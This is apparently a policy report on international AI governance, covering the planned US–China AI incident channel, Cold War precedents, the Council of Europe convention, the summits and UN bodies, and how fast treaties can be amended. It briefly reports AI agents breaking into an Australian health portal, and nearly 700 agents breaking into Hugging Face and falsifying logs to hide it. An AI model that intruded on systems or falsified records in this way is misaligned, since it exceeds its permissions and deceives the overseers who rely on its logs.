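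Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Australian portal case shows why such a requirement is needed, since OpenAI told the agency concerned about a month after recording the breach. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but the reports go to a state agency. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules focus on harm to networks, so they might not cover a dangerous incident inside a laboratory.

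The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other about incidents. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would give both sides practice and early warning, but it could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully. The governments could send routine reports about minor intrusions and call immediately about anything that threatens lives.

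In the most serious cases, reporting an incident quickly matters more than defining it precisely. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. She distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government would report its own attack, but a victim could still use the channel to ask whether another government was responsible.

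Triolo thought the channel would also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. They would have to be on call day and night, understand the incident well enough to explain it, and have the authority to contact companies and ministers. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up offices of this kind, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in their capitals to exchange notices about missile launches and arms control.

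Companies and governments will also want to protect their secrets. An honest notice might reveal what an unreleased model can do, or identify a security flaw that the other country's hackers could use before anyone fixed it. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The two sides could limit the first notice to a few facts, such as when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it was continuing and what the company was doing to stop it. They could also promise not to use notices for intelligence or trade purposes, although neither could check whether the other kept the promise.

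If a company's own records are unreliable, a government could honestly tell its rival that an AI incident is over when it isn't. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the teleprinters and the encryption. Each government had to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

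The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the agreement to create it was signed. The United States and China had published nothing comparable about their AI channel ten weeks after the September summit in Washington. The comparison is slightly unfair because the hotline's negotiators settled the technical details before signing, while the AI channel began as a sentence in a summit statement.

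Operators sent test messages over the hotline every hour, so both sides would have quickly noticed a failure. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty. The United States used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes it was sending were going to help the ship, not join the war. The message helped because Soviet forces could see the planes without knowing their purpose, and an AI incident could create the same uncertainty.

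The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after years of harassment between their warships. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and avoid aiming guns or missiles at passing ships in simulated attacks. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss complaints.

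Dangerous encounters became less common, although relations between the two countries were improving anyway. The navies kept meeting when relations worsened again in the 1980s, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail there. Much of the agreement's value came from letting naval officers routinely settle small cases every year without involving their leaders, usually with photographs as evidence.

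Most discussion of the US–China channel concerns what to do after an incident. An AI version of the 1972 agreement would also include rules for preventing incidents, such as keeping experimental agents off live foreign networks. The closest thing to such rules so far is only a plan, by Bessent, to exchange methods for testing models before release.

Both Cold War agreements were legally binding, though commentators who cite them as models for a political promise tend to overlook this. They took effect on signature, without a US Senate vote. The United States and China could similarly make their channel binding without a long ratification if they agreed on what it required.

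The record of crisis communication between the United States and China is less encouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. China has sometimes cut off contact to show displeasure, whereas Soviet leaders treated the hotline as useful in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that both know about this weakness.

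### Did the November talks happen, and is the channel open?

On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but by early December neither government appeared to have published the participants or results of a separate dialogue session. Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November round, or they may have met without announcing it. The deadline in both September texts has passed, so the session may also have been postponed.

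The evidence that the channel is operating is even weaker. When the White House announced it, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is best to treat the channel as agreed but not yet working. Some details could be secret, but the governments could not keep them all secret for long, because companies would have to know about any reporting duty.

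The Shenzhen understanding is equally undeveloped. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

### What such promises change

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. This is probably the best available test of a political promise between the two countries on a digital technology. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun about a year before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise may have reinforced a change that was already under way, but it broke down during the trade war.

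Outsiders could judge whether states kept that promise, because security firms investigate break-ins and can often work out who was responsible. A promise about satellites is even easier to check. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct tests in which a missile destroys a satellite, and more than 30 states later made the same pledge. Anyone with good tracking radar would see the debris from a violation. The promises on military AI are very hard to check, because nobody outside a headquarters can see whether an officer examined a recommendation or just approved it, and a government would have a strong reason to say that a person was in charge.

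Some experts still see value in modest promises. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the dialogue is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support, but that talks could help both governments understand the risks. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as central to their competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

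These arguments are stronger for the incident channel than for the statements about human control. Warning each other about accidents serves both countries even while they compete, and neither has to give up a weapon or slow down a laboratory. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions could slow a country down in a war, which is when the country would be most tempted to break the promise. Officers in either country who oppose handing a decision to software could still cite their own president's promise, but outsiders would find it almost impossible to observe this effect.

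Either government could show that the promises are having an effect by publishing a threshold for incidents, requiring its companies to report them, or naming the office that handles alerts. The two could also announce that they had tested the channel. The strongest evidence that the Shenzhen understanding is having an effect would be a military regulation in each country that lists the decisions a person must make. The Pentagon is already revising Directive 3000.09, so the new text will show whether the understanding has affected American policy. China publishes much less about its military rules, so a comparable change there could go unnoticed.

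The hardest test of the channel would be an incident during a crisis over Taiwan or chips, when a government might prefer not to answer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. If they want the channel to work in a crisis, they will need to staff it before one begins.

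## Which international agreements cover civilian AI?

Governments have produced many more texts on civilian AI than on military AI, but very few are binding. Only one multilateral treaty deals specifically with AI, and by late October 2026 it had not entered into force. The rest is soft law from the OECD, the G7, a series of summits and the United Nations. Legislatures have still copied some of these texts into binding law, and trade rules could give technical standards legal force. The US government rejects global regulation of AI, though it takes part in some of the talks.

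### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan also helped negotiate the text.

Parties must ensure that the development and use of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city used an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, for example, the country's government would have to ensure that officials document the system, and that anyone refused gets enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a public authority. Governments must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

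Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system's first use and again after a significant modification. The laws of war have no explicit rule that modified weapons must be tested again. Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but it makes that decision itself.

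Most of these duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state that already has suitable laws may not need new ones. The treaty has no inspectors or court. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports on its actions to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who said the obligations were so broad and full of caveats that they might not be enforceable.

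### What the convention leaves out

The convention excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. It is wider than the exemption in the EU's AI Act, which EU Monitor notes is for systems used *exclusively* for national security. If a government used a model both to process visas and to look for spies, the AI Act would still apply, but the state could argue that much of the work on the model was "related to" security and therefore exempt from the convention.

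The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks they create. It must declare its choice and can change it later. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A government that chose other measures could rely mostly on guidance to companies and still claim to comply. Since companies build nearly all of the most capable models, this is probably the treaty's biggest weakness.

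The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception could matter in cases like the Australian health portal, where an experimental OpenAI model broke into a live government system during training. A lawyer could argue that the convention covered such testing because it put people's privacy at risk. But the convention would have helped Australia only if the United States had been a party and had chosen to apply strict rules to companies.

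### Who has ratified it

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, but the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needed four more, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not one. If all four came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

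The treaty will probably enter into force eventually, because the threshold is low and 15 of the signatories are Council members. But it may have little effect on the leading AI developers. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, and China took no part. The EU's ratification changes little for companies in Europe, because the AI Act already applies to them.

The preamble describes the aim as a "globally applicable" framework, but few regions were represented in the negotiations. The eleven non-member states that took part included five from Latin America but none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Countries that did not take part can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

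### No duty aimed at general-purpose models

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules directed at general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in 20 jurisdictions. These jurisdictions, which include Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the EU, have no frontier developer but matter as markets or regulators. Eight of the 20 had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe convention, but the researchers concluded that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

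The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence defines AI systems broadly, using wording from the OECD, and does not single out general-purpose models. It does not mention loss of human control over AI, or AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its article on risk covers AI systems regardless of their capabilities. Its duties on privacy or discrimination could still apply to a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, as they would to any other AI system. But the convention does not require governments to have models tested for dangerous capabilities or to protect model weights from theft.

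National law in these jurisdictions fills little of the gap. Schwab and colleagues found 85 binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI. More than half were in the EU and Brazil, and ten jurisdictions had none. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required model providers to report serious AI incidents. Only the EU and South Korea used a measurable property of the model itself to decide which models their rules cover.

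The study left out defence and national security. It built its categories partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, which favours the EU in any comparison. It also measured the content of the rules but not how people respond to them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction, although it is not legally binding. Japan had no binding provisions in the dataset, so counting only binding rules would understate its influence over companies.

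### The OECD and G7 principles

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 and revised it in 2024. The text contains five principles: broadly shared benefits, respect for human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. It also advises governments on matters such as research and skills. By 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the EU. In June 2019 the Group of 20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it.

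The OECD asks governments about their policies and publishes reviews of overall progress, but it cannot penalise a government that does nothing. The Recommendation has had more influence through its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use versions of it, so wording from a non-binding text now helps determine what binding law covers.

Japan started the G7's Hiroshima Process in 2023. According to Schwab and colleagues, it was the first multilateral effort to define its scope by capability, covering "the most advanced AI systems". That October the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. In the code, the G7 asks companies to test models before and after release, publish the models' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect model weights and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Companies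 decide how to do each of these.

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code by answering a common set of OECD questions about how they find and manage risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD's analysis found that most described some way of assessing risks, but that few beyond the largest technology companies had tools such as watermarks for marking AI-generated content. Nobody audits the answers, so they show only what companies are willing to say publicly about their practices, but customers and regulators can still use them to compare companies.

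### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They also backed a regular scientific report. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The experts had full discretion over its content.

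The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish by the next summit their frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not. The signatories included the main American laboratories and Zhipu AI from China. Governments welcomed the promises but did not create a body to receive the frameworks or judge them.

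At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved from safety to investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

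The United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It called for secure and trustworthy AI, but its initiatives were voluntary and mostly concerned wider access to the technology. The summits have gained signatures partly because their declarations have become less demanding. Leading developers separately promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages. These promises are useful to countries where English is not the main language, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

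| Instrument | Who reports | What, and to whom | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Parties, once it is in force | Measures taken, to the conference of the parties | Each party's own oversight body; the conference can discuss problems |
| OECD Recommendation | Governments | National policies, to the OECD | The OECD reviews overall progress |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Answers about risk management, to the OECD, which publishes them | Nobody audits them |
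| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Safety frameworks, to the public | Outside researchers, if they choose to |

### Have companies kept their promises?

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, so most of the 20 Seoul signatories had done the easiest part of what they had promised. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. No company had promised to meet this demanding standard, so a low score does not prove a broken promise, but it does suggest that a weak document could satisfy the commitments.

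In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that resemble the G7 code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security that they don't disclose, and full disclosure could help thieves. But without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept this promise. A treaty would have the same problem unless it gave inspectors confidential access.

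Vague wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a document on the model's safety testing about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, in which it had promised transparency. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

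### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two bodies for civilian AI. Neither can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel that assesses evidence, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss what to do.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the report commissioned at the Bletchley summit, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The United States and China have two members each. The UN Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

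The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) was the panel's first publication. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The report found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. It also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late.

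Some of the panel's other findings help explain why global rules are hard to negotiate. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These countries may want a say in the rules, but they have little to offer in return and would struggle to check whether anyone followed them.

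At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the panel could, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is many more countries than belong to the G7 or the Council of Europe. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are closing.

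The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, not a text that governments had negotiated. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development if governments weigh its benefits against its risks;
- poorer countries need investment in computing power, data and skills;
- human rights, and especially children's safety, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
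- no single government or company can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none of the four limits what a developer may do. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's stated purpose as sharing experience and discussing cooperation, so it would be unfair to call the lack of rules a failure. A better test will come when the second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. By then the panel will have published its next annual report, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. If governments use that report to discuss specific measures, such as common tests or incident reports, the two bodies will have had some effect.

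### China's proposed organisation

China supports the UN process and has also proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as the headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the plan at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn. Chinese officials said the organisation would help countries align their AI policies and standards, and would share technology with developing countries.

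At the end of 2025 the organisation was still a proposal, without a published charter. States normally create an international organisation with legal powers by concluding a founding treaty, which sets out who can join, how members vote and who pays. Those terms would show whether the organisation could make rules or would mainly provide training and equipment, and how much control China would have.

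The plan appeals to governments that feel excluded from the G7 and the Council of Europe, and the Geneva summary suggests that access to computing power is a priority for many of them. Critics worry that China would use the organisation to spread its own technology and its views on surveillance and censorship. A country might accept cheap Chinese models and training without adopting China's rules, but depending on the technology would make those rules harder to refuse later.

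### How soft law can harden

A legislature can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and California's 2025 law on incident reports also requires large developers to publish them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for something similar, but it is still voluntary. Schwab and colleagues explain that following the code can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard for general-purpose models existed by July 2026.

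International trade law is a less obvious way to set rules for civilian AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards and have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it.

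The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base mandatory technical rules for products on relevant international standards. A member may depart from a standard only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Rules that follow the standard and serve one of the aims listed in the agreement are presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily, though other members can rebut that presumption.

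Peru used this rule against the European Union in a dispute about sardines. An EU regulation allowed only one European species to be sold as sardines. An international food standard allowed other species too, if the label gave more detail, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. Although the standard was voluntary, the EU had breached a treaty by not basing its regulation on it, because Peru had shown that the standard would achieve the regulation's aims. The EU then changed its regulation.

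The same could happen with AI. Suppose ISO and IEC publish a safety test for household robots, and a country then bans any robot that has not passed a different, stricter test. An exporting country could challenge the ban, and the importing country would have to defend its choice of test. An international standard can therefore weaken national protection as well as spread good practice. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and they have an interest in keeping the requirements modest.

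This route has several limits. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a robot or a medical device but probably not to a chatbot used over the internet. Trade rules on services give international standards much less weight. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a poor basis for product safety rules, because it deals with how a company is run and does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Finally, the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses at the first stage can therefore often avoid a final ruling by appealing.

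Standards are most likely to become binding in practice where a national law already refers to them or where large buyers demand certification. Trade law also puts some pressure on governments to choose international standards over their own.

### The American objection to global regulation

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. He later argued in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralised control. When the United States voted against the UN panel's members, its delegate called the panel a significant overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

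The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave more detailed reasons. It supports cooperation among like-minded countries, but says that many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that do not fit American values. It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On this view, global rules would slow the country that leads in AI and give its rivals a say in how its companies work.

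The UN bodies have no power to control anything. The panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ended with only a summary. An American official could still object that institutions often grow and that it is easier to oppose them at the start. Voluntary texts have sometimes become law, which gives this argument some support.

Another reply is that countries without frontier developers bear some of the risks of models built elsewhere. Australia could not have prevented the breach of its health portal by regulating its own laboratories. The United States can say that affected countries should deal with it directly, or regulate the products sold in their own markets. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, makes a similar recommendation from those countries' point of view. He argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that sees control over its AI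 industry as strategically vital, so other states should concentrate on how people use AI. Most of the 20 jurisdictions in the mapping already do, but rules on use do little about a model that causes harm before anyone sells it.

American companies might also gain from common rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds has extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. An agreed threshold would remove that difference, although a company that expected the common rule to be strict might prefer two sets of rules.

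American objections are also narrower than the speeches suggest. The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, agreed to an AI incident channel with China, and has its own AI supply chain project, Pax Silica, with selected countries. It objects mainly to universal bodies in which it could be outvoted and to rules that would limit American developers. A proposal that let the United States choose its partners and left enforcement to national governments would avoid much of the objection, but it would also leave out many of the 163 countries that went to Geneva.

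## How fast can existing treaties be changed?

States can change some treaties in about a year, without asking parliaments to approve each change. They built fast procedures into agreements on ships, aircraft, chemicals and the ozone layer because the technical details kept going out of date. But most of these procedures only adjust duties that states accepted earlier, and no treaty in force contains duties on frontier models that states could adjust. The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force, and every party would have to accept an amendment before it took effect.

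### Where the time goes

The total delay is the time governments take to notice a problem, negotiate a rule, get enough states to accept it, and apply it at home. Treaty reformers have mostly tried to shorten the wait for acceptance. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed the express acceptance of two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

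States can take years to put an agreed change into national law. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict exports of systems that deliver "intrusion software" (programs that get round a computer's defences). The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, but dropped it after security researchers complained that it would cover their ordinary work. The members reworded the control in 2017, and the American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

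### New readings and new protocols

The quickest way to update a treaty is for its parties to agree on what it means. Under the Vienna Convention, lawyers interpreting the treaty must take such an agreement into account, and nobody has to ratify it. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly ban using biological weapons, and in 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use". The parties instead declared, at a two-week conference, that any use would effectively violate the existing text. A court can also update a term without a new agreement, through evolutionary interpretation.

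Reinterpreting a treaty works only if all the parties agree. In a 2014 case about whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat several resolutions as an agreed interpretation because Japan had not supported them. The new meaning must also fit the treaty's words. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could plausibly declare that letting a weapons programme use an AI model counts as assisting that programme, but they could not read a duty to test AI models into a treaty that never mentions them.

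A protocol can create new duties, but only for the states that join it. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. Negotiators of the protocol on unexploded munitions left behind by wars got their mandate in December 2002 and finished the text within a year. The protocol entered into force about three years later, in November 2006.

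States can plan for protocols by first agreeing a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later protocols. The ozone regime began this way, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI. They also warn that many earlier framework conventions were ineffective, and recommend combining a wide scope with specific duties on issues where states already agree.

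### Rules that take effect unless states object

Under tacit acceptance, silence counts as consent. The 1974 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) introduced it for technical rules after the failures of the 1960s. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), open to all parties, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote. Under Article VIII, as published by the legal service i-law, the amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if two thirds of those voting choose it, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It enters into force six months after acceptance, except for states that objected.

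A resolution on life-saving equipment, published by the UK government (2020), took effect in close to the shortest time the procedure allows. The committee adopted the rules in May 2014, set 1 July 2015 as the date on which they would count as accepted, and brought them into force on 1 January 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the same procedure to write security rules for ships and ports, which took effect in July 2004.

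Even this procedure can be slow when the technology is new. Under a timetable the IMO set in 2024, binding rules for autonomous ships would not enter into force until 2032. Most of that delay comes from governments wanting to try out a voluntary code first, not from the acceptance period.

In civil aviation, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. A state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference, normally within 60 days of an amendment's adoption, and ICAO tells the other members. States can therefore opt out easily, but they must do so publicly, and other governments and airlines can act on that information.

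Aviation also shows that the speed of change depends on the subject. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the council took until November 2015 to adopt a standard for tracking aircraft. The standard did not apply until November 2018, because airlines needed time to prepare. In February 2016, the council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes, and the ban took effect less than six weeks later. The council made this change through technical instructions that supplement the main standards and are quicker to change.

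The International Health Regulations, which require states to report disease outbreaks that could spread abroad, also have an opt-out. After the World Health Assembly adopts an amendment, each state has ten months to reject it or enter a reservation. The amendment takes effect for the other states twelve months after the World Health Organization notifies governments. A 2022 reform shortened these periods from 18 and 24 months. In June 2024, the Assembly adopted a large package of amendments in response to COVID-19, which took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected the package two months earlier. Although the acceptance period was short, the whole process took almost six years from the first reports of the disease.

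### Adjusting numbers and lists

The Montreal Protocol is unusual because its parties can tighten a duty for everyone, including those who vote against the change. They can adjust the required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals already on the protocol's lists. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds can decide, as long as that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN circulates it, with no opt-out. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of one group of refrigerants, and the new dates became binding the following May.

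The parties cannot add a new chemical in this way. To control HFCs, another group of refrigerants, they had to adopt an amendment in 2016, which entered into force in 2019 and binds only states that ratify it. China ratified it in 2021 and the United States in 2022. The parties have never had to outvote anyone on an adjustment, so nobody knows how a large country would respond to one it opposed.

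The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has two procedures. A change to the main text needs a special conference at which no state votes against it, followed by ratification by every state that voted in favour. Technical changes, including all changes to the lists of chemicals, follow a quicker path:

1. A state submits a proposal, and the director-general has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
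3. If no state objects to that recommendation within another 90 days, it stands.
4. If any state objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.
5. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the director-general notifies them, unless they choose another period.

Without an objection, the process should take about a year from proposal to entry into force.

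The Wassenaar Arrangement updates its lists of arms and dual-use goods every year. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. Its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), requires members to take all decisions by consensus but lets each decide for itself whether to license a particular export. The lists are politically rather than legally binding, so each government has to write them into its own law.

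Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement negotiate updates to their export control list every year, but one small change took more than eleven months to reach European exporters. At their meeting of 3–4 December 2025, members removed some underwater cameras and lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reported that the change took effect in the European Union on 20 November 2026. The delay included a two-month period in which the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament could object, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* described.

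### Law-making by the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind all member states at once. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks in New York and Washington, it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

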